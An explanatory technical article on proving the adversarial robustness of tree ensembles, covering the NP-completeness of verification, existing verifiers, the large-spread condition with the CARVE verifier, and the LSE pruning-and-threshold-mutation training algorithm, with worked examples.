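# Training and pruning tree ensembles to make formal verification tractable

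## Why is it hard to prove that a tree ensemble is robust?

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of a set of decision trees into one prediction. The two best-known kinds are the random forest and the gradient-boosted ensemble. Both are common on tabular data, where each input is a row of numbers, such as the fields of an insurance claim or the readings of a motor's current sensors. In some applications, people have a reason to tamper with the row. Spammers, for instance, look for easy edits that will get a message past a filter. Verifying that an ensemble is robust on a given input means proving that no tampering within a stated limit changes the predicted class.

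Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, measured how small a change makes various models misread a handwritten digit. Boosted trees and random forests were about as accurate as the other models, which included logistic regression, a support vector machine and a deep neural network, but they were consistently the most brittle. A search for attacks cannot prove that a model is safe, because it may miss attacks that exist. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attack gives an upper bound on the smallest harmful change, whereas a guarantee needs a lower bound. That lower bound is quick to compute for a single tree but, in general, intractable for an ensemble.

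### Trees, ensembles and attackers

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a fixed number, called the threshold. The input goes left if the feature's value is at most the threshold and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. For example, a small tree over two features, x₁ and x₂, might compare x₁ with 10 at the root, x₂ with 5 at the root's left child, and x₂ with 11 at its right child. Suppose its four leaves, from left to right, hold the classes −1, +1, +1 and −1. The input (12, 7) goes right at the root and then left, so the tree assigns it the class +1.

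In a majority-vote forest, each tree votes for a class and the class with the most votes wins. Ties cannot occur with two classes and an odd number of trees. In a boosted ensemble, each tree returns a score and the sum of the scores decides the class, typically +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. A two-class forest is the special case of a boosted ensemble in which every score is +1 or −1, which is why many verifiers handle both kinds of model.

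An attacker with budget k can apply any perturbation whose norm is at most k to an input. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, and the L0 norm is the number of features changed. A model is stable on an input if it assigns the same class to the original and to every perturbed version within the budget. A model that always predicts +1 is stable on every input, so robustness on an instance is defined as both being stable there and classifying it correctly. A model's robustness score is the share of test instances on which it is robust.

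Most of the literature works with two classes, on the grounds that a problem with more classes reduces to several two-class problems. However, *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) shows that doing this by naively comparing one class with another can give incorrect results.

### One tree is easy

Each comparison in a tree splits the range of one feature at a threshold, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box with one interval per feature. The boxes of all the leaves fill the input space without overlapping. To check a tree on an input, a verifier computes the smallest change that would move the input into each box. This change moves each feature that lies outside the box's interval to the interval's nearest edge and leaves the other features unchanged. If a leaf with the wrong class lies within distance k, the attacker succeeds.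 Otherwise, the tree is robust on that input, provided it classified the input correctly.

For the small tree above and the input (12, 7), whose true class we take to be +1, the calculation gives the following.

| Box of the leaf | Class | Smallest change | L∞ | L1 | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ ≤ 5 | −1 | (−2, −2) | 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| x₁ ≤ 10, x₂ > 5 | +1 | (−2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
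| x₁ > 10, x₂ ≤ 11 | +1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ > 10, x₂ > 11 | −1 | (0, just over 4) | just over 4 | just over 4 | just over 4 | 1 |

With a budget of 2, an L∞ attacker succeeds by lowering both features by 2, but the tree is robust against an L1 or L2 attacker because both leaves of class −1 are too far away in those norms. An L0 attacker with budget 1 can change one feature by any amount and succeeds by reaching the last leaf. A claim that a model is robust therefore has a definite meaning only if it specifies both the norm and the budget.

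This takes little computation. With n nodes and d features, storing a box for each node takes time proportional to nd. Chen and colleagues reduce this to time proportional to n for the L∞ norm by computing distances during a single walk through the tree. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) achieve the same linear time for the other norms by keeping one box in memory and updating a running norm. This works because each step down the tree changes only one interval.

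### Attacks that cannot be combined

Running this check on each tree and counting the trees that an attacker can fool is sometimes enough to verify a forest. The forest is certainly stable if those trees are fewer than a majority, but the result is inconclusive if they are a majority. Calzavara and colleagues show why with a three-tree example.

The roots of the three trees compare the same feature with the thresholds 10, 12 and 17. An input of class +1 has the value 11 on that feature, and the attacker may move it by at most 2, to anything between 9 and 13. Lowering the value to 10 or below makes the first tree vote for the wrong class, and raising it above 12 does the same to the second tree. The attacker cannot reach the third threshold. The forest is robust on this input even though the attacker can fool two of the three trees separately, because no number is both at most 10 and greater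 than 12, so at least two trees always vote correctly. Adding the two perturbations together does not help the attacker either, since subtracting 2 and adding 2 leaves the input unchanged.

An attack on an ensemble must correspond to one leaf in every tree, and the boxes of those leaves must share a point within the attacker's reach. Checking one combination of leaves is easy, because Chen and colleagues prove that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, then all of them share a point, so pairwise comparisons suffice. But there are too many combinations for a naive program to check. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, point out that a small ensemble of 10 trees with 64 leaves each has 64¹⁰ of them, or about 10¹⁸. Many are impossible, like the pair of attacks in the three-tree example, but finding the worst of the possible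 ones still takes a long search.

### The proof that the problem is NP-complete

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether an ensemble gives any input a positive total score. This is strong evidence that no method can always avoid the search. Proposed solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but a fast general algorithm for solving the problem would yield fast algorithms for a huge family of problems that have resisted all attempts. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

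One half of the proof is easy, because checking a proposed input only requires running the ensemble on it. For the other half, Kantchelian and colleagues translate 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about trees. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true.

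The translation turns each variable into a feature, with a value above 0.5 meaning "true". Each clause becomes one tree with three levels of comparisons, one for each variable in the clause. The clause is false on exactly one path through this tree. For the clause "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂", it is the path on which x₀ is false, x₁ is true and x₂ is false. The leaf at the end of that path has a score of −m, where m is the number of clauses, and every other leaf has a score of 1.

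Suppose there are 13 clauses. An assignment that satisfies all of them gives the ensemble a total score of 13. An assignment that violates one clause gives at most 12 − 13 = −1, and further violations only lower the total. The total is therefore positive for some input if and only if the 3-SAT instance has a solution. A program that could always quickly find such an input, or rule one out, would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

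The theorem makes no mention of a distance, but it is a short step from there to an attacker with a budget. Start from the input whose features all equal 0.5, so that every variable is false, and allow an L∞ budget of 0.5. The attacker can then realise every assignment, and the question whether the class can change from −1 to +1 is again the 3-SAT question. For the other norms a sufficiently large budget does the same. (Strictly speaking, the NP-complete question is whether an attack exists, and a proof of robustness answers its complement. The literature generally uses the one label for both.)

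Majority-vote forests are no easier to verify than boosted ensembles in the worst case. A tree in such a forest cannot cast 13 votes, so the scores of −m have to be replaced. Each clause tree can instead vote +1 when its clause is true and −1 when it is false, alongside m − 1 added trees that always vote −1. Class +1 then wins only if all m clause trees vote for it. Calzavara and colleagues cite work by Wang and others according to which the problem mostly remains hard even for ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single comparison, although for some models whether it is hard depends on the norm.

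This hardness result concerns the worst case. Ensembles are not normally trained to encode logic problems, and Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that those produced by ordinary learning algorithms may be easy to attack in practice. Chen and colleagues sharpen the result by showing that, for K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, exact verification takes time of order nᴷ or (2Kn)ᵈ, whichever is smaller. The problem is therefore polynomial when there are few trees or few features. The hard cases have many of both, as do many of the ensembles people use.

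### What general verifiers do

Several programs attack the problem for arbitrary ensembles. They differ mainly in how they avoid listing all the combinations of leaves.

Kantchelian and colleagues use a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. One group of variables records whether each comparison is true, and another records which leaf is active in each tree. The constraints keep these consistent, so a value below 5 must also be below 8, and exactly one leaf per tree must be active. A final constraint requires the ensemble to predict the wrong class, and the solver minimises the distance from the original input.

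*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) presents a tool called SILVA. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that computes with whole sets of inputs at once. SILVA starts from one box that contains every permitted perturbation and works out which classes the ensemble could predict somewhere inside it. If only the original class remains, the input is stable. Otherwise, SILVA splits the box along the leaves of the next tree and repeats the calculation on each piece. An earlier tool, VoTE, also partitions the region around the input into boxes. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) lists both tools as complete for trees that compare one feature at a time, though Ranzato and Zanella remark that VoTE came without a formal proof of this.

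Chen and colleagues turn the ensemble into a graph. Each leaf the attacker can reach is a point, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A possible combination of leaves is then a clique with one point from each tree, meaning that every point is joined to all the others. To avoid listing every clique, their method divides the trees into small groups, finds the most harmful combination in each group and adds up the results. The sum may overestimate the possible harm, because leaves chosen in different groups need not be compatible. If even this overestimate is too small to change the predicted class, the input is safe.

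*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) presents Veritas, a search that builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time. Veritas forecasts the ensemble's output for each partial combination by assuming the most harmful leaf that is still compatible in every remaining tree, and it always extends the combination with the highest forecast. The forecast is never too low, so the search can stop at any time with a valid upper bound on the output. A variant also produces concrete inputs as it runs.

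Given enough time, an exact verifier correctly decides whether a model is robust on an instance. The mixed-integer program is exact, and so is SILVA when the attacker's region is a box, as it is for the L∞ norm. For a region of another shape, SILVA's surrounding box also contains inputs that the attacker cannot reach, and a reported attack may be one of those. An incomplete verifier never certifies an unsafe input, but it may fail to certify a safe one. The methods of Chen and colleagues and of Devos and colleagues are incomplete when stopped early. In practice, a time limit makes exact verifiers incomplete too. With a limit of one second per image, some of Ranzato and Zanella's checks did not finish, so they could only narrow the stability of a forest of 50 trees of depth 25 on handwritten digits to 43.1% ± 1.5 percentage points.

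The time needed to compute an exact answer varies widely between datasets. In the 2021 experiments of Devos and colleagues, the exact mixed-integer program took on average about 37 seconds per instance on Covertype, a forestry dataset, and 2,640 seconds on Higgs, a particle physics dataset. They calculate that checking 100,000 instances at 10 to 2,500 seconds each would take 11 to 2,890 days. Veritas, an approximate method, took about half a second per instance on Covertype and a second and a half on Higgs. Its lower bounds on the distance to the nearest attack averaged 99.2% and 88.1% of the exact value, compared with 56.9% and 46.3% for the method of Chen and colleagues. Approximation works well for someone who wants an estimate, but less well for someone who needs a verdict on an instance whose nearest attack lies just beyond the allowed perturbation, because a bound that is 12% too low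 may fail to certify that instance.

### How difficulty grows with the model

The most direct evidence on model size comes from a 2020 version of the Veritas paper, *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*. Devos, Meert and Davis trained boosted ensembles of various sizes on four datasets, placed random restrictions on the features, and used Veritas to search for the largest output each ensemble could produce under them. Veritas had 30 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem. The table gives the share of problems it solved exactly. The size columns pool all depths from 3 to 8, and the depth columns pool all sizes.

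| Dataset | 25 trees | 100 trees | 200 trees | Depth 3 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate | 85.8% | 13.9% | 10.0% | 68.1% | 5.0% |
| California housing | 100.0% | 98.9% | 86.7% | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Covertype | 100.0% | 81.1% | 46.4% | 93.3% | 50.8% |
| Higgs | 74.7% | 24.7% | 13.6% | 78.3% | 7.5% |

Smaller ensembles and shallower trees are easier to verify on all four datasets, which Devos and colleagues call unsurprising. The differences between the datasets are nearly as striking. California housing has only ten features and stays manageable throughout, as the bound of Chen and colleagues would suggest. But the number of features doesn't fully explain the difficulty, since Higgs has fewer features than Covertype and is much harder to verify.

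Robustness checks are usually easier than these problems, because a check covers only the neighbourhood of one input, which rules out most leaves before the search begins. But the same growth appears in them too. Ranzato and Zanella ran SILVA on 10,000 test inputs from Sensorless, a dataset of electric motor signals, with an attacker who could move each feature by 1% of its range. For boosted ensembles of depth 7, the total time was about 13 seconds with 15 trees, 108 seconds with 20, and 24,699 seconds (almost seven hours) with 30. Doubling the number of trees from 15 to 30 multiplied the time by nearly 2,000. With 30 trees, going from depth 5 to depth 7 multiplied it by 24. Even in the largest of these models, 99% of the inputs took under 30 seconds each, while a few took many minutes.

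The number of trees is still only a rough guide to how hard an ensemble is to verify. The difficulty depends on how many leaves the attacker can reach and how their boxes overlap. In the 2021 experiments, the mixed-integer program ran fastest, at 0.66 seconds per instance, on a 1,000-tree ensemble that distinguished the digit 2 from the digit 6, and Devos and colleagues say they do not know why.

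There are therefore two ways to make the proof easier before running a verifier. One is to restrict how the trees interact, so that conflicts like the one between the thresholds 10 and 12 cannot arise. The main example is large-spread ensembles, in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart. The other way is to leave the interactions unrestricted and prune trees, subtrees or leaves after training, so that a general verifier has less to search.

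## What lets a large-spread ensemble be checked in polynomial time?

Verification is NP-complete for arbitrary tree ensembles, but a narrower class may still be easy to verify, and developers can choose to train only models in that class. Calzavara and colleagues call this approach verifiable learning. Developers start from a restricted kind of model that has a provably fast verifier, then design the training algorithm to produce models of that kind. Usually, they train the most accurate model they can and then look for a verifier that can handle it.

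Training for easy verification has a different aim from robust training, which tries to produce models that are hard to attack. A model trained for easy verification may still be fragile, but verification will quickly show that it is. Calzavara and colleagues treat any gain in robustness as a by-product. They also contrast their work with earlier methods for training neural networks that are easier to verify. Xiao and others, for example, encouraged sparse weights and other properties that reduce a solver's work. Those methods speed up verification in experiments but don't formally bound its running time. For tree ensembles, the large-spread restriction allows verification in polynomial time in every case.

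In a 2023 conference talk, Calzavara and colleagues said they arrived at the restriction by identifying what makes the problem NP-complete and then limiting the shape of the ensemble to rule it out. The problem is hard because different trees can compare the same feature with nearby thresholds. The translation from 3-SAT depends on such trees. A variable that occurs in five clauses becomes a feature that five trees compare with 0.5, so a change that makes one clause true may make another false. If every variable occurred in only one clause, 3-SAT would be trivial, because one could satisfy each clause separately.

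### The large-spread condition

The spread of an ensemble is the smallest distance between two thresholds on the same feature in different trees. In symbols, the spread of an ensemble T is

ψ(T) = min |v − v′|,

where the minimum runs over all features and over all pairs of thresholds v and v′ that two different trees use for that feature. The ensemble is large-spread for an attacker with budget k if ψ(T) > 2k.

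The condition compares only thresholds on the same feature in different trees. Thresholds within a single tree may therefore be as close together as the training data suggest, and an ensemble in which no two trees share a feature is trivially large-spread. For the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, the distance between two numbers is their absolute difference, so an ensemble that meets the condition for one of these norms meets it for the other two with the same budget. The L0 norm behaves differently, as explained below.

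The three-tree example from the previous section fails the condition. Its thresholds on the shared feature are 10, 12 and 17. The attacker's budget is 2, so the spread must exceed 4, but it is only 2, the distance between 10 and 12. The thresholds 12 and 17 are 5 apart, which is enough, and Calzavara and colleagues show that for an input between them, the attacker can then cross at most one. If the feature is 14, the attacker can lower it to 12 and change the branch taken in the second tree, but cannot raise it past 17. If it is 16, the attacker can raise it past 17 but cannot lower it to 12. If it is 15, the attacker can cross neither threshold. Lowering the threshold of 10 to 7.5 would make the whole ensemble large-spread, with gaps of 4.5 and 5.

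Checking the large-spread condition on a finished ensemble takes little time, because it only requires sorting the thresholds on each feature and measuring the gaps between neighbouring thresholds from different trees.

### Why a feature can affect only one tree

Suppose an input feature has the value x. An attacker with budget k can move it to any value between x − k and x + k, an interval of length 2k. This holds for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms because each is at least as large as the largest change to any single feature.

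To change the branch that a tree takes at a threshold, the attacker must push the feature across that threshold, which is possible only if the threshold is at most k away from the feature's original value x. Any two thresholds that the attacker can cross on the same feature are therefore at most 2k apart. In a large-spread ensemble, thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, so the attacker can use each feature against at most one tree.

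The tree a feature can affect depends on the input. In the example above, the same feature can affect the second tree when its value is 14 and the third tree when its value is 16. A large-spread ensemble can use a feature in many trees, as long as the attacker cannot use that feature to affect two of them on the same input. The attacker may also move the feature across several thresholds in the one tree it can affect, which is not a problem because the check of a single tree already considers all of its leaves.

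### Why the cheapest attacks can be added

The smallest attack on a single tree changes only the features that must change for the input to enter the new leaf's box. Each of those features crosses at least one of the tree's thresholds, so by the argument above it cannot cross a threshold in any other tree. The smallest attacks on two different trees therefore change different features.

An attacker can therefore carry out the attacks on two trees, A and B, at once. The feature changes that attack B do not cross any threshold in A, so the input follows the same path through A as when A is attacked alone. The same holds for B, so the conflict in the three-tree example cannot occur.

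This shows that the combined attack works, but an exact verifier also needs to know that no cheaper attack exists. A single well-chosen perturbation might conceivably fool both trees for less than the combined cost of the two separate attacks. Calzavara and colleagues rule this out by showing how to take any such perturbation apart:

1. Follow the original and the perturbed input down tree A, along the path that the perturbed input takes.
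2. Note every feature for which the two inputs fall on different sides of a threshold on that path.
3. Assign the changes to those features to A, and all remaining changes to B.

The changes assigned to A are enough to make A misclassify the input, because they send it down the same path in A as the full perturbation. The remaining changes are enough to make B misclassify it, because the changes assigned to A cross thresholds in A and so cannot affect B. Each part is at least as large as the smallest successful attack on its tree, so the original perturbation is at least as large as the smallest attacks on A and B combined. The same reasoning extends to any number of trees.

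A verifier for a large-spread ensemble can therefore solve each tree separately and combine the answers.

### Combining costs under each norm

Because the attacks change different features, the verifier can compute the size of a combined attack from the sizes of its parts, without tracking which features each part changes.

| Norm | Cost of the combined attack |
|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest of the separate costs |
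| L1 | the sum of the separate costs |
| L2 | the square root of the sum of their squares |
| L0 | the sum of the separate costs |

The rule for L2 follows from the definition of Euclidean length, which squares the change to each feature, adds the squares and takes the root. If each feature belongs to only one attack, the squares form a separate group for each attack. If two attacks changed the same feature, the rule would fail, because the two changes might cancel out. Calzavara and colleagues prove that for every Lp norm in which p is a positive whole number, the combined size can be found by raising the size of each attack to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root.

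The verifier also saves time by storing only one number for each tree, the size of the smallest successful attack, instead of a list with one change for every feature.

### The verifier CARVE

Calzavara and colleagues built these results into a program called CARVE, short for "CompositionAl Robustness Verifier for tree Ensembles". It handles two-class forests that decide by majority vote and have an odd number of trees, m, so a majority is (m + 1)/2 trees. Given an input, its true class, a norm and a budget k, the program works as follows.

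1. It runs the forest on the unperturbed input. If the predicted class is wrong, the forest is not robust on this instance and the check ends.
2. For each tree, it finds the cheapest change within the budget that leads to a leaf with the wrong class. If there is none, it records an infinite cost. A tree that already votes for the wrong class costs nothing.
3. It counts the trees with a finite cost. If they are fewer than a majority, the forest is robust.
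4. Otherwise, it sorts the costs, takes the cheapest majority and combines their costs by the rule for the chosen norm. If the result is at most k, an attack exists. If it is greater than k, the forest is robust.

Most of the computation happens in the second step, where CARVE uses the linear-time walk through a single tree mentioned in the previous section. In that section's small tree, the root compares x₁ with 10 and its left child compares x₂ with 5. For the input (12, 7) under the L2 norm, the walk tracks the sum of squared changes, which starts at zero. Going left at the root requires x₁ to fall from 12 to 10, which adds 4 to the sum. Going left again requires x₂ to fall from 7 to 5, which raises the sum to 8. The leaf has class −1, and its L2 distance from the input is √8, or about 2.83. The program then returns to the previous node, restores the old interval for x₂ and tries the other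 branch.

A path may test the same feature more than once, and a later test may force a larger change than an earlier one. The program then replaces the feature's old contribution by the new one. If Δ is the cost so far, δ is the change the feature needed before the new test and δ′ is the change it needs afterwards, the new cost is

(Δᵖ − |δ|ᵖ + |δ′|ᵖ)^(1/p).

For L∞, the new distance is the larger of Δ and |δ′|, because narrowing an interval cannot bring it closer to the input. Either update takes constant time, regardless of the number of features.

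An exact verifier must also handle the edges of the boxes correctly. An input whose value equals a threshold goes left, so raising a value to the threshold does not send the input right. Calzavara and colleagues note that the distance formula in Chen and colleagues' earlier paper overlooks this, and they correct it by requiring a change slightly larger than the distance to the threshold.

The fourth step considers only the majority of trees that can be attacked with the smallest perturbations, because every tree has one vote. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues explain in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* that all trees contribute equally to the prediction under this voting rule, so the attacker does best to target those trees. In a boosted ensemble, attacking a tree that needs a large perturbation may do more to change the prediction than attacking one that needs a small perturbation.

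Under L∞, the vote count from the third step is enough to decide whether a large-spread forest can be attacked. Each tree that the attacker can fool on its own requires a perturbation of size at most k. The size of the combined perturbation is the largest of these, so it is also at most k. The forest is therefore open to attack whenever the attacker can fool a majority of its trees one by one. This simple test was inconclusive for arbitrary forests.

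### The running time

Let N be the total number of nodes in the forest. Walking through the trees visits each node once, which takes O(N) time. Sorting the m attacks by size takes O(m log m), and combining the smallest attacks that make up a majority takes O(m), so the total is O(N + m log m). A simpler version that stores a box for every node and the full list of changes for each attack takes O(Nd + m log m) for data with d features, and is considerably slower when there are several hundred features.

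The ensemble of 10 trees from the previous section has 10¹⁸ combinations of leaves but only 1,270 nodes, since each tree has 64 leaves and therefore 127 nodes. If the ensemble is large-spread, CARVE visits those 1,270 nodes and sorts ten numbers.

Calzavara and colleagues prove that CARVE is an exact verifier for large-spread forests, meaning that it reports a forest as robust on an instance if and only if the forest is robust there. The proof depends on majority voting. Some software libraries combine trees in other ways, so the result applies only if the forest also uses majority voting when it makes predictions.

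### A worked example

In this example, a forest has five trees, each with a single comparison, and an attacker has a budget of 2. Every tree votes −1 if the feature it tests is at or below its threshold and +1 otherwise. The input is (10.4, 12.7, 21.1) and its true class is +1.

| Tree | Votes −1 if | Value in the input | Change needed to flip the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ ≤ 10 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
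| B | x₂ ≤ 12 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| C | x₃ ≤ 20 | 21.1 | 1.1 |
| D | x₁ ≤ 5 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| E | x₂ ≤ 6 | 12.7 | 6.7 |

Trees A and D share the feature x₁, with thresholds 5 apart, and trees B and E share x₂, with thresholds 6 apart. The spread is therefore 5. This is more than 2k = 4, so the forest is large-spread for this attacker.

All five trees vote correctly on the original input. Within the budget, the attacker can flip A, B or C individually, but not D or E. Three trees are a majority of five, so for some norms the count alone does not determine whether the attack succeeds, and CARVE has to combine the perturbation sizes needed to flip each tree (0.4, 0.7 and 1.1).

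| Norm | Combined cost | Verdict for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.4 + 0.7 + 1.1 = 2.2 | robust |
| L2 | √(0.16 + 0.49 + 1.21) ≈ 1.36 | not robust |
| L∞ | 1.1 | not robust |

The attack changes the input to (10, 12, 20), which makes A, B and C vote −1. This change is within the limit for an L2 or L∞ attacker, but its L1 norm is 2.2. No change with a smaller L1 norm flips three trees, so the forest is robust against an L1 attacker limited to a norm of 2.

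### What goes wrong without the condition

CARVE takes for granted that the forest is large-spread. If the forest is not, the program's answer may be wrong in either direction.

A small change to the worked example makes CARVE give a false guarantee. Suppose that tree D compares x₁ with 9.2 instead of 5, so that flipping it requires a change of 1.2. The three smallest changes are still those that flip A, B and C, and under L1 they still add up to 2.2, so CARVE would report the forest as robust. But lowering x₁ by 1.2 flips both A and D, and lowering x₂ by 0.7 flips B. Together these changes flip three trees and total 1.9, which is within the budget. CARVE misses this attack because it counts the change to x₁ separately for each tree.

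CARVE would raise a false alarm under L∞ on the three-tree example from the previous section. Each of the two possible flips needs a perturbation of about 1, so CARVE would take the larger of the two, find it below the limit of 2 and report an attack, even though the two flips cannot happen together. Anyone who receives a forest from someone else should therefore check its spread before relying on CARVE's result.

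### The condition depends on the budget

The definition of a large-spread ensemble includes the budget k, which suggests that the same forest may be easy to verify against one attacker but lose that guarantee against a stronger one. The forest in the worked example has a spread of 5, so the theorem covers every budget below 2.5. A budget of 3 would require a spread above 6, so the theorem would not apply, and the user would need a general verifier or a new forest trained for the larger budget.

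Lowering the budget causes no such difficulty, since a forest that is large-spread for one budget is large-spread for every smaller one. If an attacker can change the prediction with a budget of 2, they can also change it with a budget of 3, but a proof of robustness for a budget of 2 does not establish robustness for a budget of 3.

With a larger budget, CARVE's calculation can still be right for some inputs. In the worked example, an attacker with a budget of 3 can move x₁ to any value from 7.4 to 13.4, a range that contains the threshold 10 but not the threshold 5. The range for x₂ also contains only one of that feature's two thresholds, so adding up the smallest attacks would still give the right answer for this input. The large-spread condition is stricter than checking a single input requires because it guarantees the right answer for every input.

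The budget also limits how many trees can use a feature. Suppose a feature ranges from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.015, the largest that Calzavara and colleagues used in their experiments, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.03 apart, so at most 34 trees can compare this feature with a threshold in its range. With a budget of 0.1, at most five trees can. Many trees would normally use a feature that predicts the class well, so a larger budget takes away more of what an unrestricted forest could learn. The budget has to be chosen before training and be large enough to cover the attackers that matter.

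### What the condition means for an L0 attacker

The L0 norm ignores the size of a change, so the distance between two thresholds is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not. An ensemble whose trees share a feature therefore has a spread of at most 1 under this norm. But an attacker who may change even one feature has a budget of at least 1, and the condition then requires a spread of more than 2. It follows, again by inference from the definition, that an ensemble can be large-spread against such an attacker only if no two of its trees share a feature.

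The requirement is this strict because an L0 attacker can set a feature to any value, and so can cross thresholds in several trees no matter how far apart they are. The argument for the other norms relies on a feature moving only within an interval of length 2k.

Suppose that an attacker may change any two features in the worked example. Each of the forest's five trees tests one feature, so flipping any one tree takes one change. CARVE would add up the three smallest numbers of changes, get 3 and wrongly report the forest as robust to two changes, even though setting x₁ and x₂ to zero flips A, B, D and E.

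If no two trees share a feature, the method works for L0 as it does for the other norms, but each tree has few features to use. The forest can also have no more trees than the data have features, not counting trees that make no comparisons. The largest forests in the experiments of Calzavara and colleagues have 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6, and their images of handwritten digits have 784 features, one for each pixel. That is fewer than eight pixels per tree on average, whereas a full tree of depth 6 makes 63 comparisons and could test a different pixel in each.

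## How is a random forest turned into a large-spread one?

CARVE needs a forest in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart. Two trees conflict if they violate this condition. Standard training software does not enforce it, so conflicts are common. Calzavara and colleagues considered three ways to train a forest without conflicts.

One approach is a new learning algorithm that grows the trees in sequence and keeps each new tree's thresholds away from those already in use. Thresholds come from the training data, so the algorithm can list every possible threshold in advance. It could then remove the data that would lead to a threshold too close to an existing one.

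Another approach is to divide the training data so that conflicts cannot arise, most simply by giving each tree its own features. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, had already trained the members of an ensemble on separate groups of features, though for robustness. An attacker who tampers with one feature then affects only one member, and their algorithm guarantees that the attacker cannot affect a majority.

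The last option is to train an ordinary random forest and prune it, keeping only trees that are compatible with each other. Calzavara and colleagues chose this option in their 2023 work because it can build on mature software such as scikit-learn and does not need the large amounts of data and features that partitioning requires. They considered all three options viable and later wrote a custom learning algorithm for boosted ensembles.

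### Why selecting compatible trees is not enough

The simplest way to prune would be to train a large forest and search it for m trees that together form a large-spread ensemble. Calzavara and colleagues call this the large-spread subset problem: given an ensemble and a number s, decide whether it contains s trees that together are large-spread. They prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems described earlier.

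The proof translates the problem of finding a clique, a set of points in a graph in which a line joins every two points. Each point of the graph becomes a tree. For every two points without a line between them, the translation creates a feature that only their two trees use, and both trees compare it with the threshold 1. Two trees therefore conflict exactly when no line joins their points, so a large-spread set of s trees corresponds to a clique of s points. Suppose a graph has points A, B, C and D, with lines between all of them except A and D. Only the trees for A and D share a feature, so the trees for A, B and C form a large-spread ensemble, but all four trees do not.

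The attacker in this proof has a budget of zero, so only identical thresholds conflict. Selecting the trees is hard even in this case.

NP-hardness is the less serious obstacle to pruning, because developers train a model only once and a quick method that finds a reasonably large subset might be good enough. The more serious obstacle is that, in preliminary experiments, any two trees of an ordinary scikit-learn forest conflicted, so the largest large-spread subset was a single tree. Calzavara and colleagues attribute this to a few important features that many trees use, often with the same thresholds. Their training algorithm therefore has to alter the trees as well as select them.

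### The training algorithm LSE

The algorithm is called Large-Spread Ensemble (LSE). In their conference talk, Calzavara and colleagues described it as a combination of pruning and mutation, where mutation means changing the thresholds of already trained trees. LSE produces a forest of m trees as follows.

1. It trains an ordinary random forest with a surplus of trees, typically between two and six times m.
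2. It picks one of these trees at random as the start of a new ensemble.
3. For each remaining tree, it counts the features on which the tree conflicts with the new ensemble. It picks the tree with the fewest.
4. It adds this tree provisionally and goes through all pairs of conflicting thresholds. For each pair, it draws a random number δ, subtracts δ from the lower threshold and adds δ to the higher one.
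5. These changes may cause new conflicts, so LSE repeats the pass until no conflict remains or it reaches a maximum number of passes.
6. If no conflict remains, LSE keeps the enlarged ensemble with its altered thresholds. Otherwise, it discards the new tree and goes back to the ensemble it had before.
7. It returns to step 3 until the ensemble has m trees. If it runs out of candidates first, training fails and LSE returns no forest.

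The selection and the random changes in LSE are heuristics, but LSE checks the large-spread condition before it accepts each tree. Any forest it returns is therefore large-spread, so CARVE's answers about it are exact.

The user chooses the interval from which LSE draws δ. Calzavara and colleagues tried 0.5k to k and k to 1.5k. Changing both thresholds by δ widens the gap between them by 2δ, so one change from the upper interval adds at least 2k and is practically always enough to separate a pair. After one change from the lower interval, two identical thresholds are at most 2k apart and need at least one more change. The smaller changes distort the trees less and gave the better forest in 18 of the 24 tuned combinations of dataset, forest size and budget, although Calzavara and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the choice of interval.

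Changing thresholds cannot resolve conflicts when an L0 attacker can alter at least one feature, because no two trees in a large-spread forest can then share a feature.

### An example with three trees

The three-tree example from the earlier sections has thresholds 10, 12 and 17 on one feature, and the attacker's budget is 2, so the gaps between thresholds must exceed 4. Suppose LSE starts with the tree with threshold 17 and next adds the tree with threshold 12. These thresholds are 5 apart, so no change is needed. LSE then adds the tree with threshold 10, which conflicts with 12.

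| Step | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 10 | 12 | 17 | trees 1 and 2, 2 apart |
| After moving trees 1 and 2 by 2.5 each | 7.5 | 14.5 | 17 | trees 2 and 3, 2.5 apart |
| After moving trees 2 and 3 by 2 each | 7.5 | 12.5 | 19 | none |

The first change resolves one conflict but creates another by pushing the second threshold towards the third. The second change leaves gaps of 5 and 6.5, so the ensemble is now large-spread.

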